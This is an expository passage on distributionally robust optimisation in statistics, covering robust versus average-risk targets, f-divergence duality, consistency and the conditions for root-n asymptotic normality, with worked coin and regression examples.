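# Asymptotic normality and confidence intervals for distributionally robust estimators

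## What does a distributionally robust estimator estimate?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for fitting statistical models and making decisions when the distribution of future data is uncertain. Ordinary fitting picks the parameter with the lowest average loss on the observed data. DRO instead considers a set of distributions close to those data and picks the parameter whose highest expected loss over the set is smallest. The idea has roots in statistics, operations research and control theory. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They date the now common choice of set, a ball of distributions around the observed data, to work from 2013 onwards.

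A distributionally robust estimate varies from sample to sample, so anyone who reports one will want to attach a confidence interval. Before working out how wide the interval should be, we have to decide which parameter value it should contain, and for a robust estimator there are two candidates.

"Robust" also has an older meaning in statistics. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain that classical robust statistics deals with errors that contaminate the data before the analyst sees them, while DRO deals with a later mismatch between the data used for fitting and the conditions of use. A classical robust estimator therefore gives less weight to extreme observations, whereas a DRO estimator typically gives more weight to observations that the current parameter fits badly. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally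 Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, warn that in regression the DRO weighting can make the fit extremely sensitive to outliers.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Write $X$ for one observation, $P_0$ for the distribution that produced it, $\theta$ for the parameter, and $\ell(\theta;X)$ for the loss, a number that is larger the worse $\theta$ fits $X$. The average risk of $\theta$ is its expected loss under $P_0$, and the average-risk target $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ is the parameter that minimises it. Nobody has $P_0$, only a sample $X_1,\dots,X_n$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts the sample average in place of the expectation:

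$$\hat\theta_{\text{erm}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;X_i).$$

With the squared loss $(X-\theta)^2/2$, the ERM estimate is the sample mean, and the average-risk target is the population mean. Least-squares regression and maximum likelihood are ERM with other losses.

The robust version needs three more ingredients: a reference distribution $P$, a distance $D$ between distributions, and a radius $\rho$. The ambiguity set consists of every distribution $Q$ with $D(Q,P)\le\rho$. The worst-case risk is the largest expected loss over that set,

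$$R(\theta;P)=\sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta;X).$$

Minimising over $\theta$ gives the robust target $\theta^*$ when $P=P_0$, and the plug-in robust estimator $\hat\theta_n$ when $P=\hat P_n$, the empirical distribution that puts probability $1/n$ on each observation. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study this estimator for a broad family of distances. When $\rho=0$, the ball contains only its centre and the construction reduces to ERM.

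### Two kinds of ball

An f-divergence compares $Q$ with $P$ through the likelihood ratio $L(x)=dQ/dP(x)$, the factor by which $Q$ raises or lowers the probability of $x$. Choose a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and set $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P f(L(X))$. The chi-square divergence uses $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$; some papers drop the factor one half, which doubles the radius of the same ball. Around a sample, a chi-square ball is a set of reweightings. Observation $i$ gets probability $L_i/n$ instead of $1/n$, where the weights $L_i$ are nonnegative and average one, and the average of $(L_i-1)^2/2$ is at most $\rho$. The worst-case distribution shifts probability towards observations with large losses, and its likelihood ratio at $x$ is the worst-case weight of $x$. Reweighting cannot give probability to a value that the sample lacks, so, as the 2024 review by Blanchet and colleagues notes, an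 f-divergence ball around the sample does not contain $P_0$ when $P_0$ has a continuous density.

A Wasserstein ball lets the data values themselves move. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, use a cost $c(x,x')$ for moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $x'$, usually $\|x-x'\|^r$ for some $r\ge1$. The transport cost between $P$ and $Q$ is the smallest expected cost $\mathbb{E}\,c(X,X')$ over all ways of pairing an $X$ from $P$ with an $X'$ from $Q$. When $c(x,x')=\|x-x'\|^r$, the $r$-th root of the transport cost is the Wasserstein distance of type $r$, and the ball includes every perturbed dataset $X_1+\Delta_1,\dots,X_n+\Delta_n$ for which the average of $\|\Delta_i\|^r$ is at most the budget $\delta$.

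Suppose a coin lands tails in all ten tosses. A chi-square ball around those data contains only the coin that always lands tails, whatever the radius. With tails coded as 0 and heads as 1, a Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ also contains coins that land heads with any probability up to $\delta$, because a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ is at distance $p$ from the data.

### The central limit theorem for ERM

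Most of the theory of robust intervals copies a classical result about ERM, which Blanchet and Shapiro (2023), in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, restate for the purpose. Suppose that $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ is the only minimiser of the average risk and lies in the interior of the parameter space. Suppose also that the average risk has an invertible matrix of second derivatives there, the Hessian $H$. Finally, the gradient of the loss must have finite variance and change with $\theta$ at a controlled rate. Then, as $n$ grows,

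$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_{\text{erm}}-\theta_{\text{avg}})\;\to\;N\!\left(0,\;H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}\right),\qquad \Sigma=\operatorname{Cov}\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_{\text{avg}};X)\big),$$

where the arrow means that the distribution of the left side approaches the normal distribution on the right.

At the ERM estimate the sample average of the gradients is zero. Expanding that average around $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ shows that the error of the estimate is roughly $-H^{-1}$ times the average gradient at $\theta_{\text{avg}}$. This average gradient is a mean of $n$ independent terms with expectation zero, so by the ordinary central limit theorem it is approximately normal with covariance $\Sigma/n$. The error is then approximately normal with covariance $H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}/n$, called a sandwich variance because $\Sigma$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. $\Sigma$ measures the noise in the gradients,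 and $H$ measures how sharply the risk curves around its minimum. Where the risk is nearly flat, a little noise moves the minimiser a long way. The argument does not require the model to be correct, and if the model is wrong, ERM still estimates the parameter with the lowest average loss.

The estimator's typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the root-n rate, so four times the data halves it. Asymptotic normality means that the error multiplied by $\sqrt n$ has approximately a normal distribution in large samples, which lets the analyst approximate how often an error of a given size will occur. The standard error is $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $V$ is the variance of the limiting distribution, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The coverage of an interval is the probability, over repeated samples, that it contains its target. An interval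 is calibrated if its coverage tends to the advertised level, here 95%, as $n$ grows.

Coverage is defined relative to a target. For ERM the target is $\theta_{\text{avg}}$. For a robust estimator the target depends on how the radius of the ambiguity ball changes as $n$ grows, which should follow from the analyst's reason for using a ball.

### Why the radius matters

One reason to use a ball around the data is sampling error. The empirical distribution differs from $P_0$ by chance, and ERM fits these chance differences as well as the real features of the data. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen show that the average loss ERM attains on its own sample is, in expectation, no higher than the best risk attainable under $P_0$, while its true risk under $P_0$ is never lower than that best value. The in-sample loss is therefore too optimistic on average, and the ball corrects for this. Since the sampling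 error shrinks as the sample grows, the ball should shrink too, and for f-divergences the usual radius is $\rho/n$. Kuhn and colleagues note that when the reference distribution converges to the true one and the radius decays to zero, the robust problem reduces to the ordinary one. The target is then $\theta_{\text{avg}}$, although with a radius of $\rho/n$ the estimator keeps a bias about as large as its standard error.

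Another reason is that future data may really come from a different distribution. If a hospital fits a model to its own patients and sells it to other hospitals, collecting more of its own records won't show how their patients differ. To guard against such a difference, the radius has to stay fixed as the sample grows, and the estimator then approaches $\theta^*$, which in general is not $\theta_{\text{avg}}$. Duchi and Namkoong's limit theorem for fixed radius is accordingly centred at $\theta^*$, with no bias term. Hu and colleagues point out in a footnote that earlier authors who let the radius decay were still minimising the ordinary risk and guarding against the finiteness of the training sample, whereas Hu and colleagues fix the radius to address an actual change between training and test.

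The data also cannot determine a fixed radius. In the 2024 review, Blanchet and colleagues say that its choice depends on the decision maker's attitude to possible changes and is not purely a statistical problem. So $\theta^*$ is a family of targets, one for each radius, and an interval for it holds for the radius the analyst picked.

The two purposes get mixed up in practice. A common method is to make the ball large enough to contain $P_0$ with high probability. Blanchet and Shapiro object that a ball this large typically shifts the estimate by more than the sampling noise, and they would use one only when the analyst expects conditions to differ substantially from those observed.

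### A coin with two targets

A coin makes the gap between the targets easy to calculate. Let $X$ be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, with loss $(X-\theta)^2/2$ and a chi-square ball of fixed radius $\rho$. Any distribution in the ball is another coin, with some heads probability $q$. Its likelihood ratio is $q/p$ on heads and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ on tails, so its divergence from the original coin is

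$$\frac12\left[p\Big(\frac qp-1\Big)^2+(1-p)\Big(\frac{1-q}{1-p}-1\Big)^2\right]=\frac{(q-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

With $c=\sqrt{2\rho}$, the ball therefore contains every $q\in[0,1]$ within $c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ of $p$, which is $c$ standard deviations of $X$.

Under heads probability $q$ the expected loss is $\tfrac12\big(\theta^2+q(1-2\theta)\big)$, which is linear in $q$. For $\theta$ below one half it is highest at the largest $q$ in the ball, for $\theta$ above one half it is highest at the smallest, and at $\theta=1/2$ it equals $1/8$ for every coin. Take $p<1/2$ and write $q_+$ for the largest probability in the ball. To the left of one half the worst-case risk is

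$$\tfrac12\big((\theta-q_+)^2+q_+(1-q_+)\big),$$

and to the right of one half it only rises. So if $q_+$ is below one half, the robust target is

$$\theta^*=q_+=p+c\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

If $q_+$ reaches one half or more, the robust target stops at one half. Coins with $p>1/2$ behave as the mirror image.

If $p=0.2$ and $c=0.5$, then $\rho=0.125$ and the standard deviation of $X$ is 0.4. The robust target is $0.2+0.5\times0.4=0.4$, double the average-risk target of 0.2. The worst-case weights are 2 for heads and 0.75 for tails. The worst-case coin is more balanced than the original because a balanced coin is harder to predict. The table gives the robust target for several radii with $p=0.2$.

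| $c$ | $\rho$ | Robust target | Average risk at that target | Worst-case risk at that target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.3 | 0.085 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

At $c=0.5$, the answer 0.2 has a worst-case risk of 0.14. Moving to 0.4 lowers this to 0.12 but raises the average risk from 0.08 to 0.10 if the coin never changes.

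Suppose an analyst tosses this coin 400 times. The ERM estimate is the observed proportion of heads, $\hat p$. Here $H=1$ and $\Sigma=p(1-p)=0.16$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.16/400}=0.02$ and the 95% interval is roughly $\hat p \pm 0.039$. It contains 0.2 in about 95% of samples. For it to contain 0.4, the observed proportion would have to be about 0.35, more than seven standard errors above 0.2. With 100 tosses, the interval reaches 0.4 in only about six samples out of a thousand.

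The plug-in robust estimate is $\hat p+c\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, as long as this stays below one half. It converges to about 0.4, with a standard error of roughly 0.028 at 400 tosses. An interval built on that error is calibrated for 0.4. It would contain the true value of 0.2 only if $\hat p$ fell to about 0.1, which is five of its standard errors too low. With more data, the intervals for both targets shrink while the targets stay 0.2 apart. A 95% label therefore means very little unless the analyst names the interval's target. With the radius $\rho/n$, the same formula would have put the robust estimate only half a standard error above $\hat p$, and the two targets would have been the same.

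### When the two targets agree

The two targets differ in the coin example because the coin is biased. At $p=1/2$ both equal one half for every radius. More generally, with squared loss and a chi-square ball, both equal $\mu$ for any distribution symmetric around $\mu$, provided the worst-case risk is finite. By symmetry, the loss has the same distribution at $\mu+d$ as at $\mu-d$. The worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball depends only on the distribution of the loss, so it is the same at both points. It is also convex in $\theta$, because it is a supremum of convex functions. A convex function symmetric around $\mu$ is minimized at $\mu$, which is also the mean.

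Regression is a more useful case. Suppose $Y=a+b^\top X+\varepsilon$, with the error $\varepsilon$ independent of the covariates $X$, and we fit an intercept and slopes by squared loss. *Robust linear regression with broad distributions of errors* (2015) describes how a wrong intercept only shifts the residuals, while a wrong slope spreads them out.

Consider a predictor with the correct slopes and any intercept. Its loss depends only on $\varepsilon$, so its worst-case weights do too. Now change the slopes by $d$, adjust the intercept to keep the average prediction the same, and keep those weights, which are still allowed. Because $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X$, the weights don't change the distribution of $X$, and the expected loss rises by exactly $\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(d^\top X)$. The worst-case risk therefore rises by at least this much, so the robust slopes equal the least-squares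 slopes at every radius, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

The intercept, however, shifts when the errors are skewed. The coin example is in effect an intercept-only regression with skewed errors.

Duchi and Namkoong give another condition under which the worst-case risk and the average risk have the same minimiser, including the intercept. If, for every threshold, the same parameter minimises the probability that the loss exceeds it, then that parameter minimises the worst-case risk for every f-divergence. They show that this condition holds in a correctly specified linear model when the errors, given the covariates, have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. It also holds when the covariates and response are jointly normal with mean zero.

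These results depend heavily on correct specification. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) makes a related point about shifts in the covariates alone. If the linear model holds and the covariates vary in every direction, least squares on the training distribution predicts accurately at each point, and so does well under any other covariate distribution. This guarantee fails when the linear model is wrong, and a mixed population is a typical reason for that. Duchi and Namkoong consider groups with different means and normal noise, with an ambiguity set of all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the whole. At $\alpha=1$ the target is the overall mean. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, the target moves to the point that minimizes the largest distance to any group mean. If 90% of people are in a group with mean 0 and 10% are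 in a group with mean 1, the target moves from 0.1 to 0.5. Duchi and Namkoong find the same movement in regression when the slopes differ between groups.

The target also depends on the choice of ball. Under a Wasserstein ball with squared-distance cost, in which only the responses may move, the worst-case squared loss is $\big(\sqrt{\text{average risk}}+\sqrt\delta\big)^2$. This increases with the average risk, so the two targets coincide even for skewed errors. If only the covariates may move, the added term becomes $\sqrt\delta\,\|\theta\|$, where the norm depends on the cost. This term pulls the slopes towards zero, and at a fixed radius the pull persists as the sample grows, so this ball can change slopes that a chi-square ball leaves unchanged. The 2021 tutorial by Blanchet and colleagues shows the effect in 1,000 simulated datasets of 100 observations each, with two covariates whose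 correlation was 0.95 or −0.95. The robust estimates varied much less than the least-squares estimates but shrank towards the origin.

In classification, the 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the loss of a classifier with error rate $e$ is a Bernoulli variable with mean $e$. Its worst-case error rate over a chi-square ball is $e+c\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, which increases with $e$ until it reaches 1. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu and colleagues prove this for f-divergence balls in general, as long as the worst-case error stays below 1. They count it as a failure of DRO, since someone who uses it to prepare a classifier for changed conditions gets the one that best fits the training distribution.

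## Does the robust estimator converge to its target?

With a fixed radius, the plug-in estimator $\hat\theta_n$ is consistent if it converges to $\theta^*$ as $n$ grows. Consistency proofs for ERM start from the law of large numbers, by which a sample average converges to its expectation. That law does not apply directly to the worst-case risk, which is the highest of infinitely many expectations, attained at a distribution that changes with $\theta$ and with the sample. Convex duality removes this difficulty by rewriting the worst-case risk as an ordinary average minimized over two extra scalar variables.

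### The dual formula

Fix $\theta$, write $Z=\ell(\theta;X)$ for the loss, and take all expectations under the reference distribution $P$. The worst-case risk is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[LZ]$ over weights $L\ge0$ with $\mathbb{E}L=1$ and $\mathbb{E}f(L)\le\rho$. Put a price $\lambda\ge0$ on divergence and a price $\eta$ on total weight. For every allowed $L$,

$$\mathbb{E}[LZ]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[LZ]+\lambda\big(\rho-\mathbb{E}f(L)\big)+\eta\big(1-\mathbb{E}L\big)=\lambda\rho+\eta+\mathbb{E}\big[L(Z-\eta)-\lambda f(L)\big],$$

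because the first added term is nonnegative and the second is zero. Now drop the constraints on the two averages and choose $L$ separately at each observation to make the last bracket as large as possible. Its largest value is $\lambda f^*\big((Z-\eta)/\lambda\big)$, where $f^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. Every pair $(\lambda,\eta)$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and the lowest of these bounds is exact:

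$$R(\theta;P)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\;\eta}\Big\{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;X)-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\rho+\eta\Big\}.$$

Duchi and Namkoong take this formula from Shapiro's *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming* (2017). Kuhn and colleagues prove that the bound is exact when $\rho>0$, $f$ is continuous at 1 and the mean loss is not $-\infty$. Their proof uses the positive radius to keep the reference distribution strictly inside the ball. They also note that for divergences that grow only linearly, such as total variation, the dual needs an extra constraint involving the largest possible loss if the ball may contain distributions with mass where $P$ has none. The formula above is only for balls of reweightings of $P$.

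The scalars $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are the dual variables. With the sample in place of $P$, the robust estimator minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;X_i)-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)+\lambda\rho+\eta\Big]$$

over $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together. This is ERM with two more parameters, and it is also the starting point for the normal limit. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the objective is convex in all three arguments jointly. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, obtained such a reduction for balls in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$.

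### Why only losses above a threshold count

For chi-square the conjugate is $f^*(s)=\tfrac12\big((1+s)_+^2-1\big)$, where $(a)_+$ means $a$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. Substitute this into the dual and write $\tau=\eta-\lambda$. The objective becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(Z-\tau)_+^2}{2\lambda}+\Big(\rho+\frac12\Big)\lambda+\tau.$$

The first term falls as $\lambda$ rises and the second grows. They balance at $\lambda=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(Z-\tau)_+^2/(1+2\rho)}$, which leaves

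$$R(\theta;P)=\inf_\tau\Big\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(Z-\tau)_+^2}+\tau\Big\}.$$

Chi-square is the case $k=2$ of the Cressie–Read family,

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)},$$

which approaches the KL divergence as $k$ approaches 1. For any $k>1$ the same steps, with $\tau=\eta-\lambda/(k-1)$, give

$$R_k(\theta;P)=\inf_\tau\Big\{c_k\,\Big(\mathbb{E}(Z-\tau)_+^{k_*}\Big)^{1/k_*}+\tau\Big\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},\quad c_k=\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}.$$

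The worst-case risk is a threshold plus $c_k$ times the $k_*$-norm of the loss's excess over that threshold. Duchi and Namkoong also call this threshold $\eta$, but it differs from the $\eta$ of the first dual by $\lambda/(k-1)$. For problems that maximise a reward, *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) derives the corresponding formula for the lowest expected value over the ball.

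The threshold exists because weights can't be negative. Once an observation with a small loss has weight zero, lowering its loss further has no effect. In the chi-square case the worst-case weight is $(Z-\tau)_+/\lambda$, which is zero for losses below $\tau$ and increases linearly above it. The threshold moves with $\theta$, so an observation can have positive weight at one parameter value and zero weight at another. When the radius is small, $\tau$ typically lies below all the losses, so every observation has positive weight. KL balls have no threshold because their weights are proportional to $e^{Z/\lambda}$, which is never zero.

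For the coin with $p=0.2$ and $c=\sqrt{2\rho}=0.5$, the robust target is $\theta=0.4$. There the loss is 0.18 on heads and 0.08 on tails, and the dual solution is $\lambda=0.08$, $\eta=0.10$ and $\tau=0.02$. Both losses exceed the threshold $\tau$, so their weights are $0.16/0.08=2$ and $0.06/0.08=0.75$, which match the weights computed directly from the ball.

### Mean plus $c$ standard deviations

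When no weight reaches zero, the chi-square risk has a simpler form. Since $\mathbb{E}L=1$,

$$\mathbb{E}[LZ]=\mathbb{E}Z+\mathbb{E}\big[(L-1)(Z-\mathbb{E}Z)\big]\le\mathbb{E}Z+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(L-1)^2}\,\operatorname{sd}(Z)\le\mathbb{E}Z+c\,\operatorname{sd}(Z),$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and then by the limit $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}(L-1)^2\le\rho$. Both inequalities become equalities only for the weights $L=1+c\,(Z-\mathbb{E}Z)/\operatorname{sd}(Z)$. These are nonnegative exactly when no loss lies more than $1/c$ standard deviations below the mean loss. Under that condition,

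$$R(\theta;P)=\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell(\theta;X)+c\,\operatorname{sd}_P\big(\ell(\theta;X)\big).$$

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give this argument for the radius $\rho/n$. At that radius the allowance of $1/c$ standard deviations grows like $\sqrt n$, so for bounded losses with nonzero variance the formula is exact in large samples with high probability. At a fixed radius the allowance doesn't grow, so more data doesn't make the formula exact where it fails.

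In the coin example at $\theta=0.4$, the mean loss is 0.10 and its standard deviation is 0.04, so the worst-case risk is $0.10+0.5\times0.04=0.12$. For a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, squared loss at the centre $\mu$ has mean $\sigma^2/2$ and standard deviation $\sigma^2/\sqrt2$. The smallest possible loss, zero, is about 0.71 standard deviations below the mean, so the formula holds at the centre for $c$ up to $\sqrt2$, or $\rho$ up to 1.

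When a weight does reach zero, the mean plus $c$ standard deviations is only an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and it can exceed the largest possible loss. Suppose that $c=0.75$ and we predict $\theta=1$ for the coin with $p=0.2$. The loss is zero on heads and 0.5 on tails, with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. The formula gives 0.55, but the loss never exceeds 0.5. The exact worst-case risk also has a computational advantage, because it is always convex in $\theta$ when the loss is, while the standard deviation need not be.

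### Convergence at one parameter value

Duchi and Namkoong, in their 2018 paper, prove consistency in two steps, first for the worst-case risk at a single $\theta$ and then for the minimiser. The first step assumes that $f(t)$ is finite for all $t$ above some $t_0<1$, which every member of the Cressie–Read family satisfies, and that

$$\mathbb{E}\,f^*\big(|\ell(\theta;X)|\big)<\infty.$$

Then the worst-case risk around the sample converges to the worst-case risk around $P_0$ almost surely, meaning with probability 1 over an endless sequence of observations.

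The proof works through the dual. At a fixed pair $(\lambda,\eta)$ the dual objective is a sample average, so it converges to its expectation. With probability 1 this happens at all pairs of rational numbers at once, because there are countably many of them, and convexity extends the convergence to the pairs in between. The minimising pair stays bounded as $n$ grows because the objective rises without bound in every direction. For $\lambda$ this holds because the objective is never less than $\rho\lambda$ plus the mean loss. So the minimum over $(\lambda,\eta)$ converges too.

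### From values to minimisers

Convergence at each $\theta$ does not guarantee that the minimisers converge to the minimiser of the limit. Let $h(\theta)=|\theta|$, and let $h_n$ equal $h$ except for a dip to $-1$ at $\theta=1+1/n$, with its width shrinking to zero and small enough that the dip stays to the right of 1. Each fixed $\theta$ is outside the dip for all large $n$, so $h_n(\theta)$ converges to $h(\theta)$. But the minimiser of $h_n$ is $1+1/n$, which converges to 1, while the minimiser of $h$ is 0.

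Epi-convergence is the notion that rules this out. The epigraph of a function is the region on and above its graph, and $h_n$ epi-converges to $h$ when the epigraphs converge as sets. For functions this amounts to two requirements at every $\theta$:

$$\liminf_n h_n(\theta_n)\ge h(\theta)\ \text{ for every sequence }\theta_n\to\theta,\qquad \limsup_n h_n(\theta_n)\le h(\theta)\ \text{ for at least one.}$$

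The dip violates the first requirement at $\theta=1$, because $h_n(1+1/n)=-1$ while $h(1)=1$.

Minimisers come along almost by definition. Suppose $\hat\theta_n$ minimises $h_n$ and converges, perhaps along a subsequence, to $\bar\theta$. Let $\theta^*$ minimise $h$, and let $\theta_n\to\theta^*$ be the sequence that the second requirement supplies. Then

$$h(\bar\theta)\;\le\;\liminf_n h_n(\hat\theta_n)\;\le\;\limsup_n h_n(\theta_n)\;\le\;h(\theta^*),$$

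where the middle step uses the fact that $\hat\theta_n$ minimises $h_n$. So $\bar\theta$ is a minimiser of $h$.

For convex functions, convergence on a dense set of points implies epi-convergence. A convex function can't have a narrow dip while staying close to its limit elsewhere. If it fell from 1 at $\theta=1$ to $-1$ at $1+1/n$, it would have to fall at least as steeply everywhere to the left of 1, so its value at 0 would be at least $2n+1$ instead of staying close to zero.

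The minimisers must also stay within a bounded region. To ensure this, Duchi and Namkoong assume that the average risk is coercive, meaning that it grows without limit as $\theta$ goes to infinity in any direction within the parameter space. A regression with two identical covariates violates the assumption, because raising one slope and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. If the average risk is coercive, so is the worst-case risk, which is at least as large because the ball around $P_0$ contains $P_0$.

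Their theorem applies when the loss is convex and closed (a mild continuity condition) in $\theta$, the average risk is coercive, and the moment condition holds near the set of robust targets. The smallest worst-case risk in the sample then converges almost surely to the smallest in the population. Every parameter whose worst-case risk in the sample is within $\varepsilon_n$ of the minimum also ends up arbitrarily close to the set of robust targets, provided $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks to zero. The margin $\varepsilon_n$ allows for numerical solvers, which stop slightly short of the exact minimum. The estimates need not approach every robust target, so if several parameters tie for the lowest worst-case risk, the estimate may keep moving among them as data arrive. If $\theta^*$ is unique, $\hat\theta_n$ converges to it.

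In the coin example, the estimate is a continuous function of $\hat p$, and $\hat p$ converges to $p$, so the estimate converges to $\theta^*$. The function has a corner where the estimate reaches one half and stops, but consistency doesn't require the target to vary smoothly with $p$.

Consistency here means convergence to the robust target, so the same estimate is inconsistent for $p$. Other papers use "consistency" to mean convergence to the average-risk target. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), for example, lets the radius of a Wasserstein ball tend to zero while the ball remains large enough to contain $P_0$. Every distribution in the ball is then within twice the radius of $P_0$, and the limit points of the robust decisions minimise the average risk.

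### How heavy the tails may be

The moment condition determines whether a target exists. For chi-square, $f^*(|z|)=|z|+z^2/2$, so the loss needs a finite second moment. With squared loss, this means a finite fourth moment of the data. In general, a Cressie–Read ball requires the loss to have a finite moment of order $k_*$. When $f$ grows slowly, it penalizes very large weights only lightly, so the worst-case distribution can put more probability on the tail.

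| Ball | What the loss needs | What the data need under squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cressie–Read, $k=4$ | finite moment of order 4/3 | finite moment of order 8/3 |
| Chi-square ($k=2$) | finite second moment | finite fourth moment |
| Cressie–Read, $k=3/2$ | finite third moment | finite sixth moment |
| KL ($k\to1$) | finite exponential moment | tails about as light as the normal |

The chi-square estimator of the centre of a symmetric distribution converges to $\mu$ when the data are normal, as the sample mean does, although the two differ in any given sample because no sample is perfectly symmetric. The sample mean also behaves well on Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance. But that distribution has an infinite fourth moment, so the worst-case risk over a chi-square ball of any positive radius is infinite at every $\theta$. The robust target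 therefore does not exist, and a confidence interval for it is meaningless.

KL balls require a stronger condition. Their conjugate is $f^*(s)=e^s-1$, so the condition reads $\mathbb{E}\,e^{|\ell(\theta;X)|}<\infty$. For squared loss and normal data, this requires a variance below 1, which depends on the arbitrary units of measurement. The condition can be weakened, because dividing the loss by a constant rescales the worst-case risk without moving its minimiser. It is enough that $\mathbb{E}\,e^{a|\ell(\theta;X)|}$ is finite for some $a>0$, which holds for normal data of any variance. For data with a Laplace distribution, whose density falls like $e^{-|x|}$, the expectation is infinite for every $a>0$ because the loss grows like $x^2$.

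The worst-case risk around a sample can't exceed the largest loss in it, so the software returns a finite answer for every dataset, even when the population has no target. An analyst who wants a fixed-radius interval should therefore consider the tails before choosing the divergence. Even when the target exists, consistency does not give a rate of convergence, and for $k<2$ the best rate that holds uniformly over distributions is slower than root-n.

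### Losses that are not convex

Neural networks and many other models have losses that are not convex in $\theta$, so narrow dips become possible again. Duchi and Namkoong note that a uniform law of large numbers for the functions $f^*(\ell(\theta;\cdot))$ can replace convexity. Under such a law, the largest gap over $\theta$ between the sample average and its expectation tends to zero. Their example is a loss that is continuous in $\theta$ on a compact (closed and bounded) parameter set. The standard proof also needs one integrable function that bounds $f^*(\ell(\theta;x))$ for all $\theta$.

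The argument then needs no epi-convergence. Suppose the sample worst-case risk $R_n$ is within $\delta$ of the population worst-case risk $R$ at every $\theta$. Then

$$R(\hat\theta_n)\le R_n(\hat\theta_n)+\delta\le R_n(\theta^*)+\delta\le R(\theta^*)+2\delta,$$

so as $\delta$ shrinks, the worst-case risk of the estimate approaches the best possible. Compactness stops the estimate from escaping to infinity, and continuity then brings it close to the set of targets.

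The theorem applies to parameters that nearly attain the global minimum of the sample objective. Duchi and Namkoong concede that such parameters may be hard to find when the loss isn't convex, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a gradient method that settles in a local minimum.

Some problems lack even continuity. In a two-stage plan with whole-number decisions, for example, a small change in the first decision can make the cost jump. Krätschmer (2021), in *Asymptotics of solutions of the sample average approximation method*, replaces continuity with conditions from empirical process theory, the study of sample averages over classes of functions. He derives convergence rates and limit distributions for the minimisers, and his results cover losses that are piecewise linear in the parameter, such as those of two-stage mixed-integer programs. *Asymptotic Consistency for Nonconvex Risk-Averse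 Stochastic Optimization with Infinite Dimensional Decision Spaces* (2022) extends consistency to problems whose unknown may be a function instead of a finite list of numbers. It covers convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss, including the worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball.

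## When is the estimator asymptotically normal at the root-n rate?

To construct a confidence interval, we need to know the size and distribution of the estimator's error, which consistency does not establish. For f-divergence balls of fixed radius, Duchi and Namkoong (2018, Theorem 11) show that $\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta^*)$ converges in distribution to a normal variable with mean zero under the conditions explained below.

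### One minimisation over d + 2 numbers

Suppose $\theta$ has $d$ coordinates. Since the dual formula turns the robust fit into a minimisation over $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together, stack the three into one parameter $v=(\theta,\lambda,\eta)$ of dimension $d+2$, and write

$$H(v;x)=\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;x)-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)+\lambda\rho+\eta,\qquad g(v)=\mathbb{E}\,H(v;X).$$

The robust estimate and its dual variables form the vector $\hat v_n$ that minimises the sample average of $H$. Statisticians call any minimiser of a sample average an M-estimator, and Blanchet and colleagues summarise the proof as using duality to view the DRO estimator as one.

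The derivatives of $H$ have a direct meaning. With $L=f^{*\prime}\big((\ell(\theta;x)-\eta)/\lambda\big)$, which at the optimum is the worst-case weight of $x$, they are

$$\nabla_\theta H=L\,\nabla\ell(\theta;x),\qquad \partial_\eta H=1-L,\qquad \partial_\lambda H=\rho-f(L).$$

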